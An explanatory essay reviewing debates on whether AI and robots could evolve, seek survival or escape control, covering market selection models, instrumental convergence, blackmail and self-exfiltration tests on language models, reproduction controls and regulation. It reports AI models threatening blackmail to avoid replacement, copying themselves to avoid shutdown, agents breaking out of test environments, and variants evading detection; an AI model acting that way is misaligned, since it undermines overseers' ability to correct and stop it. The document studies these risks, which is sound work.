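In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a few researchers do the selecting. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) ask whether a whole market could do the selecting. They imagine firms that use machines to make both consumer goods and more machines. Each machine copies its own software onto every machine it builds. People decide how much electricity a machine gets, so they can always unplug it, but its software controls how it divides its output between goods and new machines. A machine of type h first builds h copies of itself, then uses any remaining capacity to make goods for people.

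Some simple numbers show how the model works. Suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and H machines sharing it equally produce

400H/(H + 100)

units of output. One unit is either one new machine or one unit of goods, and every machine wears out after one period. With 100 machines, output is 200. Half of it replaces the machines, and people get the other 100 units, which is the most they can have. The best machine is therefore one that builds exactly one copy of itself (h = 1).

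Now suppose a copying error produces one machine that builds 1.1 copies and makes 0.9 units of goods. If people can't tell it apart from the others, it gets the same electricity, and the number of its descendants grows by 10% per period. After 48 periods, they are almost as numerous as the original type. Total output has risen to about 265 units, so the economy seems to be booming, but people get only about 59 of those units. Growth stops at 300 machines, which use all their output to replace themselves and leave nothing for people.

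#### If people fully understand each machine

Buyers who fully understand the machines can pay a different price for each type. In the example, a unit of electricity, a normal machine and a unit of goods each cost 1. A firm spends 2 on a normal machine and its electricity, and earns 2 by selling one copy and one unit of goods. If buyers pay nothing for machines that build too many copies, a firm that owns one can sell only its 0.9 units of goods. Those sell for 0.9, less than the 1 that electricity costs, so the firm leaves the machine switched off and the type dies out.

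Ely and Szentes prove that a market can stay efficient in this way, but buyers have to both understand the machines and pay less for those that copy themselves too much. If buyers paid 1 for every machine regardless of type, a firm would earn just as much from the faulty machine as from a normal one, and the faulty type could still spread.

#### If they do not

When people can't tell the types of machine apart at all, the only stable outcome is that machines make nothing but machines. Ely and Szentes found that this remains true even when people can measure, with a small error, how many copies each machine makes.

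Suppose the measurement can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and that errors become steadily rarer as they get larger, reaching zero at the limit. A normal machine never gives a reading above 1.1, so people destroy all the copies made by any machine that does. For a machine that builds 1 + d copies, where d is no more than the error limit a, the average number that survive is

(1 + d)(1 − d²/2a²)

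With a = 0.1, a machine that builds 5% too many copies gets caught one time in eight and leaves 0.92 copies on average, so its type disappears. One that builds 1% too many gets caught only once in 200 times and leaves 1.005 copies on average, so its type spreads. Better measurement doesn't remove the problem, because the chance of detection depends on the square of the excess, d. As d gets smaller, that chance shrinks faster than the advantage of building extra copies, so machines with a small enough excess still spread.

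This fits the warning about phenotypic testing. Breeders can only select against what they can detect, and the variants that get through are those closest to acceptable. But the theorem describes only where the economy ends up, not how long it takes to get there. In the example, the type with a 1% excess needs about 930 generations to grow from 1% of the machines to half. If the measurement were ten times as accurate, the fastest-spreading type would need about 92,000 generations, or 460,000 years at five years per generation. That would give people plenty of time to notice that they were getting fewer goods.

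The result also depends on large errors being very rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine with a 1% excess would get caught 5% of the time and would leave only 0.96 copies, so destroying the copies of suspicious machines would work. The model also assumes that people can never correct a machine's software or decide how many copies it makes, although robot manufacturers now do both. The model therefore describes the danger of handing both tasks to the machines, even if people keep control of the money and the electricity.

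### Facts, definitions and timing

Some of the dispute is about words. Calling a crowd of users breeders or an ecosystem doesn't change which programs they copy, and neither does calling breeding a kind of natural selection. Rana and Singh, in another letter to PNAS, say that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem will be hard to use in regulation until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. For a robot factory, one could ask who can stop a design from being built, and how quickly.

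Other disagreements are about facts that people could investigate. Researchers could select agents for ability over many rounds, with and without selection for obedience, and measure whether they become harder to interrupt. They could also check whether buyers pay more for safer robots when the danger is to someone else. Boudry cites a claim that newer models score better on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as people want, and takes this as a sign that domestication is working. This is some evidence, but scores would also improve if developers were selecting models that do well on the tests and badly elsewhere.

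The two sides disagree most about timing. Müller and colleagues want regulation immediately because they think evolvable AI may appear soon. Boudry thinks current methods are far from uncontrolled evolution, but finds it plausible that AI systems will at some point go feral, through an accident or a deliberate release.

Both sides treat control over copying as the main protection against selfish machines. That control would protect people much less if a machine could start to seek survival or power within its own lifetime, before anyone copied it.

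## Must a machine evolve in order to seek survival or power?

Animals that do nothing to avoid death usually leave few offspring, so natural selection tends to remove them over time. In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, Zador and LeCun argue that animals want to survive because selection gave them that instinct. They describe intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal. Like horns or sharp claws, it is a means, and having it doesn't determine the goal. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so Zador and LeCun expect them to serve whatever goals people set.

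Zador and LeCun also compare intelligent animals. Orangutans are among the cleverest, but they live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. Zador and LeCun suspect that people link intelligence with dominance because the two went together among our primate ancestors. The comparison is decent evidence that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. It is much weaker evidence about the drive to survive, since orangutans and elephants try hard to stay alive.

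Zador and LeCun are right about where animals got their instincts, but their conclusion requires natural selection and deliberate programming to be the only sources of such behaviour.

### The coffee robot

The main reply is instrumental convergence, an idea that the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed. Agents with very different final goals may share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, because these help achieve almost any goal.

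LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed. The AI researcher Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a shutdown is p, the robot can expect

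- 1 − p if it leaves the person alone
- 1 if it presses the button.

The second number is larger whenever p is above zero. A robot that maximises its reward will therefore press the button even if a shutdown is very unlikely, without having evolved or been given a survival instinct.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, makes the same argument in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026). He expects any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals to realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Even if nobody gives it the goal of surviving, "it will derive this goal."

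LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. If they subtract a penalty k for disabling a person, pressing the button is worth 1 − k, so the robot leaves the person alone if k is larger than p. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. This risk has the same effect as a penalty.

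Russell answered that this changes the problem without refuting the mathematics. That is true, but it also means the result holds only for a robot that values nothing except coffee. The dispute is then about whether designers can list everything else that matters. For example, a penalty for pressing the button wouldn't cover locking the door so that the person can't reach the robot.

Russell's real-world example was Facebook, where LeCun worked. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. He saw this as an ordinary mistake that people had corrected, while Russell saw a very powerful system that had been running on the wrong objective. Both readings can be true, but Facebook could correct its mistake because the software did nothing to prevent it, whereas a robot like the one in the coffee example might try to prevent a correction. Yoshua Bengio, another leading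 AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of solving such problems, but that Russell would not.

### Useful goals and likely behaviour

A goal can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) gives the example of money, which would help with many of Thorstad's goals. Thorstad still wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise finds that we can't predict whether an agent will protect itself without knowing what else it values and how much. Even *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on instrumental convergence, calls a push of unknown strength "an incentive, not a prediction."

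The strength of a machine's drive for survival or power matters because the fear is about extreme behaviour. Most people want some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly points out in Quanta Magazine that a person who goes to get you a coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources.

Some researchers have tried to prove that most agents would seek power. Thorstad examines a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, based on counting. In a much simplified version, a robot can end up in one of four states, one of which is "off". If we assign rewards to the states at random, "off" is the best state only a quarter of the time, so three in four robots have a reason to avoid it.

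Thorstad objects by replacing the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the robot can never leave once it enters. With 12 states in Dreamland and three outside it, the robot would do best to enter Dreamland under 80% of randomly chosen rewards. So either engineers could make most robots harmless by giving them a Dreamland, or counting states is a poor guide to what robots will do. The second seems more likely, since engineers don't choose rewards at random.

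This is a strong objection to the claim that nearly any intelligent machine would try to disempower humanity, but a weaker one to more modest worries. A mining robot could block its shutdown signal just to finish digging a tunnel, which would already be a problem for its owners. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much unless we know an agent's goals. It predicts more for agents that, unlike a mining robot, have a good chance of near-absolute power.

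### Is a chess program a fair test?

In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, Boudry rejects the coffee argument because it treats a programmed goal like an evolved one. Animals keep their drives across situations, whereas a program's goal is usually narrow and temporary. The main example in the full essay, published by Human Progress, is chess. A chess program can't deliver checkmate if it is unplugged, but no chess program resists being unplugged one move before winning. Boudry concludes that a robust drive to survive appears only under special conditions, such as when a programmer builds it in or when selection continues for a long time without human control. Boudry would therefore drop Isaac Asimov's fictional Third Law of Robotics, which tells robots to protect their own existence.

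The chess program would behave this way even if Russell were right, because it calculates only what will happen on the board, not what will happen to its plug. A fair test would need a machine that can predict a shutdown and do something about it, and the shutdown would have to interfere with the machine's goal. If the chess program had a camera, a robot arm and a reward for every game it won this year, guarding the plug could help it earn more reward.

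Boudry's better argument is that designers can write goals differently. They could tell a machine to pursue its task only while it is running, and set its reward to zero if it resists shutdown. This solves the coffee problem if people always notice resistance. If they notice it with probability d, resisting has an expected reward of 1 − d, which is higher than the expected reward for obeying whenever d is smaller than p, the probability that people would otherwise shut the robot down. For example, if people would shut it down on one trip in five but notice resistance only one time in ten, the expected reward is 0.9 for resisting and 0.8 for obeying.

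In the 2019 debate, LeCun argued that machines able to invent new strategies for reaching an objective existed only in games and simple simulations. AI agents now plan and act on real computers, so his argument is out of date. A reader of a later essay by Boudry objects that such agents pursue goals over longer and longer periods. Another reader describes an incident in which an AI system broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident doesn't establish that the system wanted to survive, but such a program can affect far more than a game.

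Boudry's other example, from a discussion in the Human Progress newsletter, is an intelligent drone ordered to find a target and blow itself up. His point is that it has no survival instinct unless someone programs one. The reply was that it must still preserve itself until it reaches the target. Both points are correct. The drone wouldn't resist blowing itself up at the target, but it might well evade attempts to shoot it down on the way.

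The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo rejects Hinton's argument for a different reason. Di Paolo tells Quanta Magazine that a machine would care about surviving only if it had something like a living body, whose parts depend on one another and fail unless it keeps maintaining them. He imagines a robot that overheats when it works but loses its skills when it rests, so it might ask to put a job off until tomorrow. Engineers could in principle build such a robot without evolution, though it would be less useful as a servant.

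### Drives learned from human writing

Language models learn by predicting text, most of which people wrote. To predict it well, a model has to predict what frightened, ambitious or cornered people do. It could therefore reproduce behaviour that natural selection shaped in humans without going through natural selection itself.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest thinking of an AI assistant as a character that the model has learned to play. When they asked the AI model Claude why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, they started its answer with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, and it continued with a plan to make paperclips. Making paperclips is a standard goal for dangerous AI in thought experiments, and they find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training rewarded it. They also note that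 fiction has many murderous computers but few characters who are comfortable with being turned off.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the effect of such text by training small language models from scratch. The models chose between a safe action and an unsafe one that would help an AI keep running, gain resources or reach similar ends. A model trained on ordinary text chose the unsafe action 45% of the time. Removing most of the text about AI reduced this to 31%. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%.

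The 45% rate of unsafe choices is not evidence of a survival drive, because guessing would give 50%. The differences between the models are more informative, because the researchers changed only the text about AI. Adding stories of misbehaving AI raised the rate to 51%, but after further training as an assistant, that model chose the unsafe action less often than the ordinary model did.

### Role-play or a real tendency?

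The best-known test of this behaviour puts a model in charge of email at a fictional company. The emails show that an executive is about to replace the model and is having an affair. Some models have threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancels the replacement. Boudry considers this role-play because nearly every detail of the story points towards blackmail and the model continues the story as a human writer might.

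Hinton has cited another case, in which a chatbot copied itself to a new server to avoid replacement. Quanta Magazine traces the story to a test by Apollo Research, but Hinton says his remarks relied on a different document. Apollo told the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. It also included an email explaining how the chatbot could copy itself, so the test is poor evidence of a spontaneous will to live. That doesn't refute Hinton's argument, which is about machines that protect themselves to achieve goals people gave them.

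Some Anthropic researchers partly agree with Boudry about the cause. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that an older Claude model treated such tests as the start of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned about AI from text. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories of well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

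The behaviour can be role-play and still have causes inside the model. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers found a pattern of activity in a Claude model that they associate with desperation. When they artificially strengthened it, the model blackmailed people more often than its usual 22% of the time. Strengthening a pattern linked to calm made blackmail less frequent. The model was an early version that Anthropic didn't release, and the experiment doesn't show that it felt anything.

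In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the old system and once as the new one, with the same performance figures. Most models favoured themselves in both roles in more than 40% of cases, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5%.

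The researchers call this self-preservation, but a salesperson who argued for whichever product they had to sell would get the same score. Longer reasoning also reduced the bias, from 77% to 33% in one pair of related models. If the models were working out that they had to survive to reach their goals, as Hinton expects, we might expect more reasoning to strengthen the bias, so the result fits imitation better.

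*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It rates the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the behaviour but comes from narrow and often artificial tests. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the danger is. Newer systems could show more or less of this behaviour.

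The cause matters for prevention, because better stories may reduce imitation but do little about a badly chosen goal. It matters less for the immediate danger, since a robot that blocked its off switch because robots in stories do so would be just as hard to stop as one that had worked out a reason. Mitchell and Boudry both warn against giving today's AI systems free access to a bank account, even if the systems are only playing a part.

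### If robots never evolve

Uncontrolled evolution would probably produce machines that protect themselves, but machines that never evolved might do so too, just as a house can burn down without being struck by lightning. The sceptics' argument works only if dangerous drives come solely from natural selection, and the coffee robot is a counterexample in principle. Whether real machines will resemble that robot, and how far they will imitate the behaviour in their training text, are separate questions.

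Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a dangerous robot is 1% from uncontrolled evolution, 5% from planning towards a badly chosen goal and 5% from imitation, and that these are independent. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 10.7%. Ruling out evolution would lower it only to about 9.8%. With other numbers, evolution could account for most of the danger, but we can't find out whether it does by studying evolution alone.

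The causes may also interact. If a robot learned from stories to ignore shutdown commands and could build copies of itself, natural selection could spread the habit just as it spread the faulty receivers in the mine. Human control over copying could prevent that spread, but it wouldn't stop a robot from learning the habit from stories.

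## What harm could evolving robots do, and how could their reproduction be controlled?

Robots could do serious harm without seeking power or being especially clever. A swarm of locusts can strip the crops from a whole region without meaning farmers any harm. Eiben and colleagues use locusts to illustrate one of the three risks they see in robot evolution, which they call multiplication, maladaptation and domination.

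They think evolving robots need special precautions because engineers design only the process that produces the robots, which Eiben and colleagues call "second order engineering". Evolution also produces many failures for each success, so a site that evolves physical robots will build a lot of odd machines that nobody planned, and some could hurt people before selection removes them.

### Multiplication, maladaptation and domination

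Multiplication means that robots become so numerous they use up space, energy or materials that people need. Suppose the robots in the mine share a 10-megawatt power line with a town that uses half of it. If there are 50 robots at first, their number doubles every year, and each draws two kilowatts on average, they will use the other half in less than six years and need the town's half too a year later.

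These robots could overload the line without evolving, since exact copies would do so just as quickly. The risk comes from unchecked copying, though natural selection would make it worse. People could also overload the line while choosing every design themselves. For example, if ten mining companies share it, each may order more robots than the line can support.

Maladaptation means that robots get better at a task in a way that harms people. Eiben and colleagues imagine robots that dismantle houses for the stone or cut up car tyres for the rubber, and in the extreme case hurt people who get in their way. This can happen even when people control selection. If they choose which building robots to breed by how much wall each one finishes in a day, a robot that takes bricks from the house next door will beat one that drives to the quarry. Its design will spread unless people also check where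 the bricks came from.

Robots could dominate people without violence. They might become cleverer, stronger or more even-tempered than people, who would then let them make more and more decisions. Eiben and colleagues compare such robots to a parent who limits where a child may go for the child's own good.

For example, a town might use robots to run its water supply and always keep the designs with the fewest breakdowns. After 20 years without a failure, the last engineer who can work the pumps by hand retires. People still choose which robots to copy, but they can no longer do without robots. Nobody has been hurt, but Eiben and colleagues count the loss of human autonomy as a harm. This harm doesn't require robots to have a drive for power. They would need one, from uncontrolled selection or some other source, to fight people for control.

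### Why animal-level intelligence could be enough

Eiben and colleagues argue that evolving robots could be dangerous without being superintelligent, because a robot has a body that can do damage. Robots could also work together, as ants and wasps do, on tasks far beyond any one of them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives a simpler example, the rabies virus, which has no brain but has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects.

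These examples show that great harm doesn't require much intelligence. But ants, locusts and viruses also reproduce quickly from what they find around them, and robots can't. Large animals that reproduce more slowly have often done badly against people, and Boudry notes that our ancestors drove several to extinction. A robot that needs a factory-made processor for each offspring is in a weaker position than such animals, which don't need factories to reproduce. So how fast robots can reproduce, and how much help they need, may matter more than how intelligent they are.

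### A central place for reproduction

Eiben and colleagues' strictest proposal is to let robots reproduce only at a central site, with 3D printers and assembly machines that people control. The staff could count the robots, test each one before releasing it and limit the number built per day. If the site builds ten a day and each lasts five years, there will never be more than about 18,000 at once. A program could also check each new design file, delete it if necessary before anyone builds the robot, and keep a complete family tree.

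The reproduction site would have a "kill switch" that stops all reproduction. This wouldn't stop the robots already at work, so people would need another way to switch those off. Eiben and colleagues' 2012 paper on embodied evolution also describes a "freeze switch", which would end evolution once the robots were good enough but leave them running. A switch that only closes the reproduction site is closer to a freeze switch.

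Robots might find a way to reproduce elsewhere. Eiben and colleagues call this the "Jurassic Park scenario" and consider it very unlikely. They are surely right as long as robots can't make their own motors and chips.

A person might also fail to press the switch. People grow fond of machines, and robots could evolve big eyes or pleasant sounds that lead someone to give them extra energy or let them reproduce. The robots wouldn't have to understand why this worked. If staff scrapped 10% of plain robots in each round but only 5% of appealing ones, and the two kinds were otherwise equal, the appealing ones would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 85 rounds.

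Some people may also come to see the robots as a form of life, because they reproduce and have evolved. Eiben and colleagues leave open whether stopping them would be more like switching off a machine or killing an animal. Even if the robots felt nothing, an operator who wasn't sure of that might hesitate to stop them.

### Prediction and built-in values

People could also try to predict where evolution is heading and intervene early. Robots are easier to study than animals because they can record everything they sense, do and send to one another. Eiben and colleagues admit that nobody can yet predict the evolution of robots in the real world, and that some of its results may be unpredictable in principle, but they argue that forecasts of weather and epidemics are useful without being right in every detail. This argument is reasonable for numerical predictions, such as how soon the robots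 will overload the power line. It is weaker for new behaviours, which a simulation may leave out altogether.

Prediction also depends on data, and robots might evolve to stop sharing it. Eiben and colleagues consider this a more realistic way of escaping control than secret reproduction, and suggest a compulsory recorder like an aircraft's. Someone would still have to check the recordings in time to act on them. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* describes an incident in which more than 1,200 AI agents broke out of a developer's test environment and attacked outside systems. The developer didn't notice until a company that had been targeted began tracking the attack.

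A third measure is to build in goals that make a robot safe, which Bostrom calls "value loading". For example, engineers might make robots with no tendency to reproduce outside the central site. In an evolving population, though, a mutation can remove this restraint, so Eiben and colleagues want the site to check every new robot for the right values before letting it out.

Suppose one new robot in 1,000 has lost the restraint and the check catches 99% of those. Then one new robot in 100,000 gets through, or about one every 27 years if ten are built a day. That is a good result as long as the robot still can't build anything outside the site, but if it can, one may be enough to start uncontrolled reproduction.

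The check will also favour robots that pass it without having the property it is meant to verify, as Avida's organisms did when they copied themselves slowly only during the test. *Diagnostic testing and the evolution of detection avoidance by pathogens* models a similar problem in medicine, where testing and isolating patients can select for germs that the tests miss. In one of its models, this happens only above a certain level of testing. If isolation works badly enough, no amount of testing selects for germs that avoid detection, presumably because detected germs still spread, so avoiding detection gives them little advantage. Likewise, a robot test with no consequences for failure would not select for robots that evade it, but it would not protect anyone.

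### An ingredient that people supply

The remaining control is to make robots depend on something they can't get for themselves. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), Ellery and Eiben worked out such a control for machines that would copy themselves on the Moon from local rock. The design was far from complete; the printed electric motors were nearly ready, but the researchers hadn't yet managed to print the vacuum tubes that would serve as electronics.

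The machines would need table salt from Earth, because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. Without it they couldn't make some of their magnets, silicone or glass, or keep their metal-extraction process going. They would also need tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from special ore sites near the lunar south pole. A central depot would hand these out. People could stop sending salt or close the depot.

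Withholding salt is a strong control because no change to a design file can create sodium. But it would take effect slowly, since the machines could keep using stored and recycled salt. Ellery and Eiben add that supply depots would become bottlenecks as the population grew, and that withholding salt wouldn't work on Mars. It wouldn't work on Earth either, so the withheld ingredient there would have to be something like an advanced processor.

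Biologists have tried a related method on living things. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* describes a bacterium that depends on an artificial nutrient to survive. In each generation, about 1.4 in 100,000 cells mutated and no longer needed it, or about 14 in a population of a million. The researchers concluded that the method wasn't practical by itself.

One likely reason is that the bacterium carried a gene for a toxin and needed the nutrient to make the antidote. A mutation that broke the toxin gene would let it survive without the nutrient. A robot with a built-in device that shuts it down when a permit expires has the same weakness, because a fault in the device removes the control. A robot that lacks salt for its magnets has no such device to break. We should therefore trust a missing material more than a built-in lock, provided that the robots can't find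 the material or do without it.

### Should self-copying machines evolve at all?

Ellery and Eiben distinguish self-copying from evolution, which people often treat as one ability. A machine that makes exact copies of itself doesn't evolve, and a central factory can produce evolving robots that can't copy themselves. On the Moon, they would use machines that copy themselves but suppress their evolution.

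Ellery and Eiben want to keep the copying because it increases production so quickly. If each machine builds two others per generation, one machine becomes about two million in 13 generations. A factory that made ten a day would need almost 550 years to build as many. They therefore reject a central factory as impractical, though they call it the most aggressive safeguard. Two years later, Eiben and colleagues made a central factory their first proposal. The Moon machines in the earlier paper are meant to multiply, whereas the robots in the later one are meant to adapt to places that nobody knows well enough to design for.

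To stop evolution, Ellery and Eiben would protect the design file with error-correcting codes, which add extra bits that let a machine detect and repair mistakes. Human cells copy DNA with about one error per 100 million letters. Space systems routinely achieve one wrong bit in a billion, and Ellery and Eiben would like one in 10¹⁵.

Suppose the design file has a billion bits and the population makes a million copies of it. An error rate of one per billion bits would produce an average of one mistake per copy, while a rate of one per 10¹⁵ bits would produce an average of one mistake across all million copies.

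They also suggest storing perhaps five copies of each instruction and letting the majority decide. If each stored bit is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least three of the five are wrong is about

10p³

With p at one in a million, this gives a chance of one in 10¹⁷, which means a 1% chance of any mistake across the million files. That is a large gain for few extra resources. But the errors may not be independent, because a burst of radiation or a fault in the checking circuit could damage all five copies at once. Ellery and Eiben accept that copying errors might eventually appear, in which case their approach would have slowed evolution but not stopped it.

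Another safeguard is a counter that ends a line of robots after a fixed number of generations, much as the shortening ends of chromosomes limit how often a cell can divide. The counter needs especially good protection, because a line whose counter breaks will outlast all the others.

Engineers could also make every mutation prevent reproduction, as in the proposal to encrypt the instructions of nanomachines. Ellery and Eiben cite experiments in Avida in which some self-copying programs couldn't evolve because every mutation stopped them from reproducing. *Fail-safe genetic codes designed to intrinsically contain engineered organisms* describes a milder version for living cells, using genetic codes meant to slow adaptation. It uses simulations to estimate how often established organisms would then outcompete the engineered ones. Slower adaptation helps only if there are rivals, and robots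 on the Moon wouldn't have any.

Exact copying doesn't prevent changes that a machine makes on purpose. Ellery and Eiben would therefore fix the strength of the connections in each machine's neural network, so that it couldn't learn, and let machines receive messages but not send any to one another. Fixing the connections creates a practical problem, because printed circuits vary and each network may need some adjustment to work. A machine run by a modern AI model would be much harder to restrict in this way, since people usually use such models for their ability to solve new problems.

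Ellery and Eiben also considered letting the machines learn and evolve within limits, but they are sceptical. They write that "partial control is no control", or even worse than none, because it gives people an illusion of control. This is too strong as a general rule, since all their own safeguards are partial too, but it is a fair warning to anyone who thinks choosing a good fitness score is enough to steer evolution.

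### How imperfect control breeds resistance

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distrust any control on evolving AI that is less than 100% effective, because the AI that resists it survives. In a passage of their PNAS paper that Boudry quotes, they compare such controls to antibiotics, which leave behind resistant bacteria. The shutdown signal in the mine had the same effect.

Suppose there are a million machines that copy themselves, and 100 of them are variants that are harder to find. In each round, people remove 99% of the ordinary machines but only 90% of the variants. The survivors then copy themselves until there are a million machines again, and the next round starts.

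| After round | Ordinary machines left | Variants left | Variants' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9,990 | 100 | 1% |
| 3 | 9,901 | 990 | 9% |
| 4 | 9,091 | 9,090 | 50% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 91% |

One variant in ten survives each round, compared with one ordinary machine in 100, so the variant's share rises about tenfold per round while it is rare. The control also becomes less effective, removing 99% of all the machines in the first round but less than 95% in the fifth, although nobody has changed how it works.

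The example assumes that survivors can rebuild the population between rounds, that both kinds copy themselves equally fast, and that new machines inherit whatever makes the variant harder to find. If the survivors can't build anything, the second round leaves about 100 ordinary machines and one variant, and the third probably leaves one machine or none. If the variant survived only by luck, such as being behind a rock when the search party came past, the next generation will be as easy to find as the last.

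A control doesn't have to be perfect to succeed, even when robots copy themselves and pass on their traits. If it removes 90% of the robots with a variant, each survivor has to leave more than ten machines, counting itself, before the next round, or the variant will die out. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes can grow tenfold in a little over an hour, but robots that double their numbers every year would need more than three years. If people removed 90% of these robots once a year, a population of a million, all with the variant, would be gone in about nine years.

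So the antibiotic argument is much stronger for software than for robots. It is right about what a control selects for, but the population may still die out. People eradicated smallpox, although Boudry points out that it is the only human disease they have eradicated.

Using several controls at once also helps. If one machine in 10,000 can evade the first control and one in 10,000 can evade the second, and the two abilities are independent, only one in 100 million can evade both. If people try the second control only after the first fails, the machines that evade the first have time to multiply and can evolve resistance to one control at a time. The paper on the artificial nutrient also recommends combining several methods of containment.

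Farmers sometimes use pesticides to contain pests instead of trying to wipe them out. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent When Resistance to It Threatens the Patient* reports a belief, based on decades of experience in agriculture, that this keeps pesticides working for longer. The surviving ordinary pests compete with the resistant ones and hold them back. The paper finds that containment could sometimes help patients too, but in other cases would fail sooner than aggressive treatment. For robots, containment would mean living with a wild population indefinitely, which makes little sense while there are few of them and they reproduce slowly.

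Boudry expects neither side to win outright, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. Boudry thinks a long arms race is more likely than the end of the world, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt the wild ones. But parasites and predators run short of food when their victims become rare, whereas robots that could make all their own parts wouldn't depend on people in this way. The HUN-REN Centre warns that such robots would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. Boudry's comparison is more reassuring for robots that still depend on human factories.

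Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that people need complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems. For robots, that would mean something like Eiben and colleagues' reproduction site. It is hard to see how people could achieve such control over software that anyone can download and copy.

### Measuring whether a system can evolve

A regulator would first have to know which systems need such control. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" to examine both an AI model and the whole system around it. The assessment would cover Lewontin's three conditions, the system's ability to copy itself, and what it can reach. Variation could come from a system that rewrites its own code, and inheritance from memories, instructions or tools that persist in later versions. Some versions could spread more than others because of test scores, sales or success at evading removal.

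Rana and Singh would require developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records showing where each version's instructions, memories and other parts came from. They would also allow release only under fixed conditions. An agent couldn't rent cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would need a digital signature that people could revoke, and it would have to pass shutdown tests in situations unlike those it was trained on.

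They call these conditions thresholds, but most of them are yes-or-no rules. The letter gives no limit for the number of unsupervised copies or the amount of inherited change. The rules are still clear enough to apply to a robot factory. An inspector could check whether the factory can order its own parts, whether a person approves each new design, and what happens after someone presses the switch.

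Lineage records would also help settle who is responsible for an accident. Eiben and colleagues worry that nobody may be responsible if the harmful trait arose by mutation several generations after people designed the system. They want every robot's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who understands how the process works and why it matters morally. They admit that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet that standard.

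### What the law covers now

The closest thing to a rule on machine reproduction is Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act. It lists risks from powerful general-purpose models, including models "making copies of themselves" or training other models, and also mentions their ability to control physical systems. A recital explains a law's purpose but doesn't forbid anything by itself.

The EU's code of practice for developers of these models is more specific. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks, including loss of control, and reduce any that are unacceptable. A *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which METR hosts, lists self-replication among the possible causes of a loss of control. But the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to AI systems built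 with them. If a mining company connected such a model to a robot factory, the chapter would cover the model's developer but not the mining company. It wouldn't cover anyone if the robots ran on small evolved networks like those in the Lausanne experiments.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a framework for managing AI risks. According to the National Law Review, the framework recommends being able to shut systems down, but it is voluntary. Rana and Singh object that frameworks like this cover what a model can do and how people intend to use it, but don't identify the point at which a product becomes a population whose members persist, change and compete.

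Britain has no comprehensive AI law, and its government recently rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI models, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. A private member's bill would ban superintelligent systems, but such bills rarely become law. The bill's definition of these systems, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can get round or displace human authorities. That might include fairly simple robots that evaded every attempt to switch them off, if they did enough damage, but it would not include robots that overloaded a town's power line while obeying every order.

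Regulators would also struggle to tell whether a system had crossed one of Rana and Singh's thresholds. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no AI system disclosed so far designs its own successors, and that the leading laboratories don't report systematically on how much of their research AI now does.
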